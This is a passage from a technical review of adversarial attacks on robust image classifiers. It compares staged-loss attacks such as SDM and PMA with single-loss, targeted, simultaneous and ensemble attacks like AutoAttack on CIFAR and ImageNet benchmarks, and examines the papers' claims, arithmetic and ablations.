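Liu and colleagues argue that lowering the $n$-th largest probability raises the largest wrong-class probability. It does, because the probabilities add up to 1, but it also raises the true class's probability. If the third class's probability in the example fell to zero, the strongest wrong class would rise from 20.2% to 22.4%, and the true class from 30.3% to 33.5%. The model would still be correct, since only the logits of the two leading classes determine which of them wins. Lowering another wrong class's probability can help the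 attack only indirectly, by leading the search through a different part of the allowed set.

### A possible rounding error in stage 2

The multiplier of ten billion is harmless in exact arithmetic but may cause rounding errors on a computer. For the example image, the numerator of $L_2$ contributes about $10^{10}$ to the derivative with respect to $P_{\max}$. The denominator contributes about $10^{19}$ through $P_{\max}$ and the same amount with the opposite sign through $P_{(2)}$. These two terms should cancel and leave about $10^{10}$.

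Single-precision numbers hold only about seven significant digits, so adding $10^{10}$ to $10^{19}$ gives $10^{19}$ again. If the software does this addition before it cancels the large terms, it computes a derivative of zero with respect to $P_{\max}$. That leaves only the derivative with respect to $P_y$, so stage 2 repeats stage 1. The results for short runs, discussed below, fit this explanation.

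### What the proof establishes

Liu and colleagues justify the stages by arguing that their objective, $P_{\max} - P_y$, combines two aims that are neither independent nor identical. One aim is to lower $P_y$ and the other is to raise $P_{\max}$. They consider how the full list of probabilities changes when only the true class's logit falls, and how it changes when only the strongest wrong class's logit rises. With $\Phi$ for the sum of the squared probabilities, the cosine of the angle between the two changes is

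$$\cos = \frac{P_y + P_{\max} - \Phi}{\sqrt{(\Phi - 2P_y + 1)(\Phi - 2P_{\max} + 1)}}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the changes point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. For the example image, $\Phi$ is about 0.169 and the cosine is about 0.51. The paper proves that the cosine is always positive and below 1, and says that this partial correlation makes direct optimisation harder and likely to end in a local optimum.

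The proof treats the logits as free variables, but an attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects all the logits. The attack depends on the angle between $\nabla_x(-P_y)$ and $\nabla_x P_{\max}$, which varies with the network. With three or more classes, the same probabilities can occur with pixel gradients that point in the same direction or in opposite directions. The Gradient Imbalance Ratio of Ma and colleagues at least uses gradients with respect to the pixels.

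A positive cosine also means that, at the level of logits, pursuing either aim also advances the other. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a conflict between the aims or to pursue them one after the other.

### Results on small images

The main tests in the 2026 paper cover four defences, two architectures and three datasets. PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and SDM each took 500 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, while Auto-PGD had ten runs of 50 steps. AutoAttack used its own settings. The error rates under attack given here are for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

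| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 47.66% | 45.96% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 53.24% | 51.39% |

SDM beats PGD by 5.04 points on average here. Both attacks used the same fixed step size, so larger steps can't explain the lead, as they could in the main comparison for Margin Decomposition. However, much of the lead reflects the known weakness of cross-entropy. SDM's average lead over the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the margin, is only 1.82 points, ranging from 0.68 to 2.90 across all 24 combinations of defence, architecture and dataset.

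The Carlini-Wagner attack penalizes large changes, so its results may not show how well the margin would work by itself. Neither paper includes 500 steps of plain PGD on the margin between probabilities, which would be the most informative control.

The average lead of 4.23 points over Auto-PGD in this table is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues do not say which loss Auto-PGD used, but its results stay within a point of PGD's and well below the Carlini-Wagner attack's on three of the four defences, which suggests that it used cross-entropy. In the 2025 paper, SDM beat the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD by 2.80 points on average and the DLR version by 1.57.

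SDM also broke most of the images that the Carlini-Wagner attack had broken but PGD had not: 170 of 190 on ResNet-18, 173 of 192 on GoogLeNet and 186 of 202 on VGG-19. When FAB or the Jitter attack replaced Carlini-Wagner, SDM again broke about nine in ten. SDM therefore covers most of PGD's known failures, but the selection favours SDM because it excludes every image that PGD broke.

Under the Euclidean norm, with a budget of 1.0, the average lead over Auto-PGD on ResNet-34 was 5.44 points. The Carlini-Wagner attack is no longer a useful baseline there, since it was weaker than PGD on all four CIFAR-10 defences. The printed Euclidean update must contain an error, because it scales the gradient to length 1 and then takes its sign, which cancels the scaling. With the stated step size of 0.2, a single step on a CIFAR-10 image would be about 11 times as long as the budget allows.

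### Comparison with AutoAttack

In the 2026 paper, the average error rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 0.25 points lower under SDM than under AutoAttack, and SDM uses 15% to 20% of the computation. SDM is stronger by 0.09 and 0.22 points on the two networks with standard adversarial training, and weaker by 0.29 to 0.67 points on the other six.

In the 2025 results, SDM beat AutoAttack on TRADES, MART, HAT and LOAT by 0.19 to 0.71 points. These tests used WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, with 1,000 steps and the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Under the Euclidean norm, SDM was 0.33 points behind on MART but ahead on the other three defences.

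The longer runs may account for some of this difference, but the two papers must also have attacked differently trained networks. For HAT on the same architecture and dataset, SDM's error rate is 47.94% in the 2025 paper and 54.66% in the 2026 paper, even though the 2026 run had half as many steps. A difference of a fraction of a point in either direction is therefore weak evidence about which attack is stronger in general.

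Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average error rate by 1.18 points in the 2025 paper and 0.41 points in the 2026 paper. SDM may be more useful as part of AutoAttack than as a substitute for it, at least when computing time is plentiful.

### Tests on ImageNet

The 2026 paper also reports attacks on six ImageNet models, five of them robust models from RobustBench, using 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. SDM was the strongest single attack on all six. Its average lead over Auto-PGD was 1.24 points, less than a third of its lead on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34.

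Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only one of the six models, a vision transformer named Swin-L, because AutoAttack requires so much computation. AutoAttack reached an error rate of 70.52% in 111.92 hours on one graphics processor. SDM reached 70.31%, which is 0.21 points lower, in 3.12 hours, or about 3% of the time. Swin-L misclassified 21.38% of the images without any attack, so each attack succeeded on a little over three fifths of the images that the model had originally classified correctly.

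The saving comes almost entirely from taking fewer steps. Ranking the classes adds little work compared with running the network forwards and backwards. A single step of SDM took about 10% longer than one of PGD on CIFAR-10 and about 2.5% longer on ImageNet.

### Larger budgets

Liu and colleagues write that SDM is the strongest attack at every budget they tested, but their own figures contradict this. For standard adversarial training on ResNet-34 with CIFAR-10, the error rates were:

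| Budget | PGD | Auto-PGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.53% | 31.81% | 33.21% |
| 8/255 | 56.55% | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| 12/255 | 78.79% | 79.79% | 80.16% |
| 16/255 | 92.12% | 92.93% | 92.63% |
| 20/255 | 97.78% | 98.27% | 97.92% |
| 24/255 | 99.43% | 99.60% | 99.46% |

With CIFAR-100 and the Euclidean norm included, Auto-PGD is stronger in 12 of 24 comparisons, all at larger budgets. Its lead in those 12 is at most 0.53 points, but it appears on both datasets and under both norms.

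One likely reason is that a larger budget lets the attack push the true class's probability below 10% more often, which guarantees that a ten-class model misclassifies the input. A better choice of loss then adds little, while Auto-PGD still benefits from restarts and an adaptive step size. SDM's lead at 8/255 therefore can't be used to predict its lead at other budgets.

The images that SDM produces at 8/255 seem to stay misclassified more often after further changes. The team flipped them, shifted them by four pixels and added two kinds of random noise, and SDM had the highest error rate of the four single attacks in each case. This matters to someone who wants an adversarial image to still fool a classifier when captured by a noisy camera, but not for measuring robust accuracy.

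### How much do the stages contribute?

The 2026 paper tests several ways of dividing a fixed number of steps, on standard adversarial training and MART with two architectures and two datasets. These are the average error rates on the eight networks, with the two single-loss attacks added for comparison:

| Attack | Total steps | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SDM, two stages of five steps | 10 | 63.81% |
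| SDM, five stages of two steps | 10 | 67.22% |
| SDM, five stages of four steps | 20 | 68.58% |
| SDM, two cycles of five five-step stages | 50 | 68.74% |
| SDM, four cycles of five 25-step stages | 500 | 68.82% |
| PGD | 500 | 64.44% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 500 | 67.24% |

Ten steps of SDM match 500 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack on average, and 50 steps come within 0.08 points of SDM's own 500-step result. SDM is most useful to an evaluator who can run only a few steps per image.

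In the ten-step test, five stages beat two by 3.40 points on average. (Liu and colleagues give the difference as 4.54 points, which doesn't match their table.) This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more stages, because the number of steps on each kind of loss changes as well. The two-stage attack uses cross-entropy for five steps and the probability margin for the other five, while the five-stage attack uses cross-entropy for two steps and the margin or a related ratio for the other eight.

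The two-stage results are also surprisingly poor on MART, where the margin normally works much better than cross-entropy:

| MART network | Two stages, 10 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Five stages, 10 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 48.22% | 48.47% | 52.78% | 53.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.39% | 51.50% | 56.62% | 57.70% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 72.58% | 72.53% | 76.78% | 77.11% |
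| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 73.34% | 73.37% | 77.25% | 77.76% |

The two-stage attack stays within 0.25 points of PGD on cross-entropy in every row. Five steps on a working margin loss should have closed some of the gap of 4 to 6 points between PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The results match what would be expected if rounding had made stage 2 repeat stage 1. In that case, the two-stage attack would never use the margin, and the test would only confirm that some form of margin loss is better than none. Comparing the gradient signs in stage 2 with those of the probability margin would show whether this happened.

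With more steps, how they are divided into stages hardly matters. At 20 steps, the best and worst of three arrangements differ by 0.19 points on average. Using ten stages, which covers every rank on CIFAR-10, does slightly worse than using five stages with twice as many steps each. At 50 steps, the four arrangements are within 0.03 points of one another, although one has only 48 steps. Repeating the cycle gains 0.02 points over a single cycle with longer stages.

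Liu and colleagues name the choice of cycles, stages and steps as the main limitation of SDM, because they have no theory to guide it. Their measurements suggest that this is a minor problem for attacks of at least 20 steps. The measurements also provide little evidence that pushing down the third, fourth and fifth classes in turn is essential, because every test beyond ten steps uses at least five stages.

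Liu and colleagues insist that the stages must run in the set order, but neither paper includes a test of this. SDM is an effective attack, but their explanation for it is unproven because they did not swap the stages, leave out the first one or run stage 3 alone for the full number of steps.

### Training with the attack

Liu and colleagues also used SDM to make adversarial examples for training. They replaced PGD in five training methods with a ten-step version of SDM, keeping the budget of 8/255 and the step size of 2/255, and attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 steps. The error rates for four of the methods changed as follows:

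| Training method | Without an attack | Under Auto-PGD on DLR | Under SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 17.89% → 16.11% | 52.86% → 50.58% | 53.30% → 51.12% |
| MART | 18.87% → 14.64% | 50.36% → 49.76% | 52.35% → 50.17% |
| HAT | 13.27% → 12.90% | 47.08% → 46.51% | 47.94% → 47.03% |
| LOAT | 15.70% → 13.24% | 47.71% → 45.75% | 48.72% → 46.85% |

Over all five methods, training with SDM lowered the error rate on clean images by 2.03 points and the error rate under attack by 2.20 points. Improving both is valuable because making a classifier more robust often lowers its accuracy on clean images.

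Most of the gain under attack, however, comes from images the network used to misclassify even without an attack. Among the images each network classified correctly before the attack, SDM caused MART to misclassify 41.3% with the old training and 41.6% with the new. The share fell from 43.1% to 41.7% for TRADES, from 40.0% to 39.2% for HAT and from 39.2% to 38.7% for LOAT. Training with SDM made these networks more accurate but hardly changed how well they resist attacks on images they already classify correctly.

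A milder training signal could explain this pattern. PGD is designed to maximize cross-entropy, whereas most of SDM's steps optimize a margin or a ratio, so SDM's images may have a lower cross-entropy even when they fool the network. Training on them would then interfere less with learning the clean images. Liu and colleagues did not measure the training loss of the two kinds of images.

The measured benefit also depends on the test attack. For MART, the error rate fell by 5.40 points under PGD, from 45.91% to 40.51%, but by only 0.60 points under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. A team that tested the new defence only with PGD would have greatly overestimated its improvement. The paper has no AutoAttack results for the retrained networks.

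## Can a better single loss or a simultaneous attack do the same?

Changing the loss partway is one way to make an attack explore more than one direction. An attacker can also aim at each wrong class in turn, use a single loss whose direction shifts during the run, maximise several losses at once, or combine attacks and spend extra steps only on some images. More gradient steps strengthen almost any attack, so a fair comparison with staging has to account for the compute each attack uses.

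### One run for each wrong class

An attack on the untargeted margin pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently has the largest logit. That class may change from one step to the next, and the first one may be a poor target. In 2019, Gowal and co-workers proposed running PGD separately for each wrong class $t$, maximising $z_t - z_y$ each time. The attack succeeds if any of these runs finds a misclassified image.

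Dividing the search in this way loses nothing in principle, because the two maxima can trade places:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \, \max_{t \ne y} \, (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \ne y} \, \max_{x' \in S(x)} \, (z_t - z_y)$$

The separate searches can be much easier, though. If every logit is a linear function of the pixels, $z_t - z_y$ has the same gradient everywhere, and a single sign step of $2\varepsilon$ takes the image to its maximum. The untargeted margin is the largest of several such functions, so it can have a different local maximum for each class, and PGD may stop at one that isn't the highest.

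In the three-class example from Robey and colleagues, the untargeted margin is $|x_1| + x_2$. It has a kink at the starting point $(0, -1)$, so it gives no direction for moving $x_1$. Targeting the third class changes the function to $x_1 + x_2$, and one step of length 0.8 along its gradient reaches the misclassified point.

Attacking a fixed target class doesn't eliminate imbalanced gradients, because the gradients of $z_t$ and $-z_y$ can still point in opposite directions. The earlier one-dimensional example has only one wrong class, so a targeted attack on it takes the same steps as the margin attack and fails in the same way.

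The cost grows with the number of classes. With 100 steps per target, it is:

| Classes | Wrong classes | Steps per image, all targets | Steps per image, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 99,900 | 900 |

AutoAttack's limit of nine targets keeps the cost constant but leaves out 990 of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

### One untargeted run instead of many targeted ones

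Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), tested whether a single untargeted run could replace the targeted ones. Their solution is itself a staged attack that runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy in the initialisation phase and untargeted DLR afterwards. For a model without randomness, the initialisation phase needs only one gradient, so cross-entropy seems to direct only the first step, but that step is large because Auto-PGD's initial step size is $2\varepsilon$.

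A stronger version adds a few steps before the DLR stage that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class by maximising the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed. For a correctly classified image, following the gradient of this reversed loss lowers the logits of the true and tenth-ranked classes and raises those of the third and fourth. The attack therefore moves the image towards some lower-ranked classes before DLR concentrates on the leading wrong class.

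These are the robust accuracies of four networks of the same architecture at a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | DLR throughout | Cross-entropy, then DLR | With the inserted steps | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

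On all 12 models in the study, the stronger version fell 0.01 to 0.70 points short of the targeted attack. The targeted attack took five to eight times as long on the eight models that the pair attacked without extra restarts, and less than twice as long on the other four, where the pair used five restarts.

Swapping the two losses made the attack weaker on all eight models where Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried it. The first stage is so short that the swap changes the loss for nearly the whole run, so this test mostly compares cross-entropy with DLR as the main loss.

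Switching from cross-entropy to DLR may also have a side effect. Auto-PGD returns to the point with the best loss so far whenever it halves the step size. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is negative or zero until the model misclassifies the input. Unless the attack resets its record of the best loss after the first step, it may keep returning to an early point, which would change the search for reasons unrelated to the order of the losses. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not mention a reset.

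Their results give little support for their recommendation to replace untargeted DLR with the staged attack in ensembles. When they combined each untargeted attack with the targeted one, the choice between DLR and the staged versions changed robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points on 11 of 12 models. On the twelfth, DLR did better by about 0.1 points. The staged attack can substitute for the targeted attack with less computation, but it breaks few images that the targeted attack misses.

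### A loss that shifts its own direction

The probability margin, $P_{\max} - P_y$, comes closer to staging than its formula suggests. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* splits its gradient into two familiar parts:

$$\nabla_x (P_{\max} - P_y) = P_y \, \nabla_x(-\log P_y) + P_{\max} \, \nabla_x \log P_{\max}$$

One part is the cross-entropy gradient, and the other raises the probability of the strongest wrong class. The logit of every other wrong class $j$ gets the weight $P_j(P_y - P_{\max})$, which shrinks to zero as $P_y$ and $P_{\max}$ become equal.

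Take an image with invented probabilities of 0.80 for the true class, 0.08 for the strongest wrong class and 0.04 for each of three others. Later in the run, they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05. With the weight on the true class's logit scaled to −1, the weights on the wrong classes are:

| Loss and moment | Strongest wrong class | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, early | +0.40 | +0.20 |
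| Probability margin, early | +0.61 | +0.13 |
| Cross-entropy, late | +0.73 | +0.09 |
| Probability margin, late | +0.98 | +0.01 |

An attack that uses the probability margin as its loss first raises the scores of several wrong classes and later concentrates on one. This resembles running cross-entropy before the margin loss, the order that worked best for Antoniou and colleagues, but it doesn't require choosing when to switch losses.

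Used as the only loss in Auto-PGD, the probability margin beat the best of cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR on all 29 models tested. Its average lead was 0.23 points on ten CIFAR-10 models and 1.22 points on 11 ImageNet models. But with 100 steps of ordinary PGD, it was weaker than Antoniou and colleagues' staged attack on 28 of the 29 models, and the average gap over all 29 was 0.54 points.

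The paper's main method, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), is the two-stage version already described, so its success doesn't show that a single loss is enough. On all 29 models, PMA gave a lower robust accuracy than every other individual attack in the comparison, including the two-stage attack on logits, which it beat by up to 0.55 points. The gains from a better loss and from staging therefore seem to add together.

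PMA also came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on every model and took about 3% as long. The paper reports that PMA beats AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but the printed results show it ahead on two and tied on the third.

### Correcting for floating-point errors

Other losses keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits first, because numerical errors can spoil its gradient when the model is very confident. These errors come from rounding and underflow, which turns numbers too small to store into zero.

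Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the true class first, and two other models give the same logits multiplied by 20 and by 120. In single precision, the cross-entropy gradient has these weights:

| | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 40, 20, 0 | Logits 240, 120, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact size of the true class's weight | 0.335 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 8 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| Computed size of the true class's weight | 0.335 | 0 | 0 |
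| Computed weight of the second class | 0.245 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Effect on the attack | works normally | ignores the true class | has no direction |

Rounding $P_y$ to 1 spoils the middle column, and underflow spoils the last.

Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), divide the logits by the gap $\Delta$ between the two largest before they compute cross-entropy:

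$$L = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta}, \, y\right), \qquad T = 1$$

The attack recomputes $\Delta$ at every step but treats it as a constant when it takes the gradient. In the example, all three models end up with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The loss is named MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors".

Yu and Xu tested MIFPE with 100 steps of PGD, momentum and a shrinking step size. It beat GAMA, the attack with a fading term, on all 19 CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, by 0.07 to 0.52 points on 18 of them. On the other, a defence called Neural Level Sets, GAMA left 79.69% robust accuracy and MIFPE left 40.06%. GAMA's losses all use probabilities, so they underflow when the two largest logits differ by thousands, as they do in this model. Staging cannot help if every stage has the same numerical fault. Attacking the plain logit margin left 40.07%, so avoiding softmax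 was enough here.

Floating-point errors explain less of MIFPE's success on ordinary models. On a network trained with TRADES, the gap between the two largest logits never exceeded 10, far below the level where underflow begins. Yu and Xu ran PGD on that network in half, single and double precision, and the result hardly changed. If rounding were the main problem, double precision should have made PGD stronger. Yu and Xu instead conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy.

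Rescaling also changes which classes the attack pushes up, and this may matter more. Suppose the true class leads three wrong classes by 2, 4 and 5. Plain cross-entropy gives the closest of them 84% of the upward push, while MIFPE gives it 63%. When the leads have shrunk to 0.1, 3 and 4, plain cross-entropy gives the closest class 93%, and MIFPE gives it almost all of the push. Like the probability margin, MIFPE spreads the push over several classes early in the attack and concentrates it on one later, and this shift is larger than with plain cross-entropy.

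The million-scale evaluation ran both MIFPE and Antoniou and colleagues' staged attack on its 29 models, again with 100 steps. The staged attack was stronger on 18, MIFPE on eight, and they tied on three. The results differed by at most 0.19 points except on one ImageNet model that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, where the staged attack led by 3.24 points. So on most of these models, one well-scaled loss did nearly as well as a simple change of loss. PMA beat MIFPE on all 29, though usually by less than 0.3 points.

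*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* replaces the fixed $T = 1$ with a value chosen at each step to keep the relative error small. For an image the model still classifies correctly, that value maximises $\frac{T}{\Delta}(1 - P_y)$, where $P_y$ is the true class's probability after rescaling. With two classes, the best $T$ is always about 1.28, and with logits of 2, 1 and 0 it is about 1.15. Both values are close to 1, which helps explain why the new version improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points. The paper's formula for the best $T$ contains terms that depend on $T$, so an attacker has to solve it numerically.

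GAMA beat this improved version on four of the five CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models in the paper, by 0.14 to 0.36 points. In Yu and Xu's earlier tests, the original MIFPE beat GAMA on the same models. GAMA's figures are identical in both papers, but the step-size schedule for the rescaled losses changed from linear to cosine. When the differences are this small, the choice of schedule can decide which attack is stronger.

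### Adding noise to the loss

A model with very small logits is also hard to attack with cross-entropy, because softmax gives all classes similar probabilities. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) introduces a loss called Jitter, designed for both very small and very large logits. Jitter divides the logits by their largest absolute value, multiplies the results by a constant and applies softmax. The attack then maximises the Euclidean distance between the resulting probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

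This distance is larger when the wrong probability is concentrated in one class. This loss therefore correctly ranks the two images from Liu and colleagues that cross-entropy ranked wrongly. Without the rescaling, the squared distance is about 0.56 for the correctly classified image and 0.76 for the misclassified one.

Jitter also adds fresh random noise to the outputs at each step, which changes how strongly the attack pushes towards each wrong class. This resembles Output Diversified Initialization, except that the randomness lasts for the whole run. The noise didn't help with cross-entropy, which uses only the true class's output.

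On a defence by Jin and Rinard with very small logits, Schwinn and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Loss in Auto-PGD | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy with rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| Euclidean distance with rescaled logits | 18.13% |
| The same, with noise | 7.54% |

Rescaling made the largest difference, but the noise removed more than half of the remaining robust accuracy. Jitter was stronger than the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses on all 19 CIFAR-10 models in the study. Its lead was 13.79 points on Jin and Rinard's defence and at most 2.28 points on the others.

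Schwinn and colleagues did not test a staged attack. But ten of their models also seem to appear in Yu and Xu's tests, and the two papers' cross-entropy results for these models differ by no more than about 0.2 points. The models' robust accuracy is 0.11 to 1.04 points lower under GAMA than under Jitter. This comparison across papers is rough, because the attacks may differ in more than their losses.

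### Several losses at once

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, maximise several losses simultaneously with a small set of perturbed images, or candidates. If $f_i(\delta_k)$ is the value of loss $i$ for candidate $k$, their attack on $m$ losses with $n$ candidates maximises

$$g = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu} \right)^{-1}$$

For a small $\mu$, the inner sum approximates the highest value that any candidate reaches on loss $i$, and the outer sum picks out the lowest of those values. Here is an example with two losses and two candidates:

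| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Best in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Loss B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The set scores 0.6, the lower of the two best values. Alone, candidate 1 would score 0.1 and candidate 2 0.2. Each candidate can therefore specialise, and the attack focuses on the loss where the set as a whole does worst. An exact minimum would send the whole gradient through one loss and one candidate, and the search could keep switching between them. The smooth version also sends some of the gradient through the other losses and candidates.

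The main version uses eight losses: cross-entropy, the margin, DLR, a boosted form of cross-entropy and four formulas found by automated search in earlier research. With five candidates and 50 steps, it broke more images on ten of 17 models than eight separate Auto-PGD runs, one per loss, but the differences never exceeded 0.2 points. Using the losses together thus gave about the same result as using them separately, with 250 gradient computations per image instead of 400.

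Guo and colleagues then checked which losses each of the strongest candidates contributed to. They put the losses on a common scale and counted a candidate as contributing to a loss if it reached at least 75% of the set's best value for that loss. About 61% of these candidates on CIFAR-10 and 58% on ImageNet contributed to all eight losses. Most of the others contributed either to cross-entropy, the margin, DLR, boosted cross-entropy and two of the searched losses, or to the remaining two searched losses.

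By this measure, the standard losses add little to each other, and the searched losses complement them better. The team built a smaller attack from three searched losses, drawn from both groups, and compared it with one that combines cross-entropy, the margin and DLR. These are the error rates under attack with a single candidate:

| Model | Cross-entropy alone | Three standard losses | Three searched losses |
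|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2021, CIFAR-10 | 31.43% | 31.19% | 33.51% |
| Gowal 2020, CIFAR-10 | 31.89% | 31.63% | 33.91% |
| Rebuffi 2021, CIFAR-10 | 30.45% | 30.23% | 33.03% |
| Salman 2020, ImageNet | 59.02% | 58.82% | 60.86% |

On every model, an attack that combined the three standard losses was slightly weaker than one that used cross-entropy alone. Antoniou and colleagues used the same losses one after another and improved on the best single loss, so losses that work well in sequence may not work well when combined.

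Differences in scale may be part of the reason. The formula weights all losses equally, so the loss with the lowest values dominates. As printed, one of the searched losses is always at least $e^{10}$ (about 22,000), so it can have almost no influence on the eight-loss attack unless the code rescales it. The three searched losses in the smaller attack have much more similar ranges. It would also help to know how well each of those three works alone, since the best of the eight separate runs always used a searched loss.

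Guo and colleagues did not test against a staged attack, but four of their CIFAR-10 models also appear in the million-scale evaluation. With five candidates, the eight-loss attack came within 0.14 points of Antoniou and colleagues' staged attack on all four models, using 250 gradient computations to the staged attack's 100. The three-loss attack came equally close with 50 gradient computations on the three models where the two can be compared. This is the best sign that a simultaneous attack can match simple staging without more gradient computations, although it rests on three models and two separate sets of experiments.

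### Spending more effort on some images

An ensemble can save steps by spending fewer of them on some images than on others. AutoAttack, for example, skips images for which it has already found an adversarial example. Adaptive Auto Attack, which a team led by Ye Liu introduced in 2022, adapts its starting directions to the model and stops early on images that look hard to attack.

The million-scale evaluation limited Adaptive Auto Attack to 100 steps on seven CIFAR-10 models. PMA was stronger on all seven, by 0.51 to 2.84 points on six of them. The figures for the seventh repeat another model's and are probably a copying error. The 100-step limit leaves Adaptive Auto Attack few steps to redistribute, so this test is weak evidence of how it performs in longer runs.

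Combining different attacks was more productive. Adding targeted Auto-PGD to PMA lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points across the 29 models. The pair beat AutoAttack on every model and took about a quarter of its time. On the ten CIFAR-10 models, expanding the ensemble to 17 attacks gave a robust accuracy at most 0.18 points below AutoAttack's on nine models and 0.99 points below it on the tenth, which mixes the outputs of two classifiers.

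### Results side by side

Three of these studies use the same CIFAR-10 model, which has a clean accuracy of 92.44%. The rows marked "yes" come from the million-scale evaluation and are the safest to compare. The rows marked "roughly" use the same model but come from another team's experiment. The rows marked "no" use a different model and can be compared only with each other.

| Attack | Kind | Model and budget | Gradient steps | Robust accuracy | Comparable? |
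|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the logit margin | single loss | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 100 | 68.22% | yes |
| PGD on the probability margin | single loss | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 100 | 68.10% | yes |
| PGD on MIFPE | single loss | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 100 | 67.51% | yes |
| Antoniou and colleagues' attack | staged | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 100 | 67.46% | yes |
| Margin Decomposition | staged | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 100 | 67.42% | yes |
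| PMA | staged | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 100 | 67.33% | yes |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | ensemble | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 100 | 68.49% | yes |
| AutoAttack | ensemble | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 4,900 | 67.31% | yes, but far more steps |
| Cross-entropy, inserted steps, DLR | staged | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 100 | 67.44% | roughly |
| Targeted DLR | one run per target | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 900 with nine targets | 67.29% | roughly |
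| Eight losses, one candidate | simultaneous | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 50 | 67.75% | roughly |
| Eight losses, five candidates | simultaneous | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 250 | 67.51% | roughly |
| GAMA | staged | Neural Level Sets, 0.031 | 100 | 79.69% | no |
| PGD on MIFPE | single loss | Neural Level Sets, 0.031 | 100 | 40.06% | no |

### Where staging keeps an advantage

Staging helps most clearly when an evaluator can run only about 100 steps per image. That is too few for targeted attacks and ensembles, and PMA is the strongest individual attack in the largest comparison. Its advantage over MIFPE is small, however, and the attack that uses three searched losses may be just as good with 50 steps. A staged run also needs enough steps to finish. Dividing PMA's 100 steps among five restarts weakened the attack, raising measured robust accuracy by 0.23 to 0.46 points on the six models tested.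 Sequential Difference Maximization did well with only ten steps, but none of these studies compares it with the improved single losses at that length.

Staging has an advantage over a full set of targeted runs when there are many classes, because the full set needs more computation with every added class. The evidence is mixed on whether staging beats a better single loss. Antoniou and colleagues' attack beat MIFPE on all 11 ImageNet models, but on the eight CIFAR-100 models it did better on one, tied on two and did worse on five.

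For defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, the existing comparison is between Margin Decomposition and targeted DLR, and staging helped on some defences but not on others. The tests of the probability margin, MIFPE and MOS-Attack include none of the four most imbalanced defences, so it is unknown whether a better single loss could replace staging there. Similar results from a single-loss attack and a staged attack would not be enough to settle this, because both can overestimate robustness. On a network trained with the MMA defence, the improved version of MIFPE left 47.05% robust accuracy and GAMA left 48.07%, but AutoAttack left only 39.76%.

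## How can one tell whether the order did the work?

A staged attack usually differs from the attacks it is compared with in more than the order of its losses. It may take more steps or larger ones, start from better points, or spend most of the run on a better loss. To test the order, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same and compare the planned order with several alternatives.

### What to hold fixed

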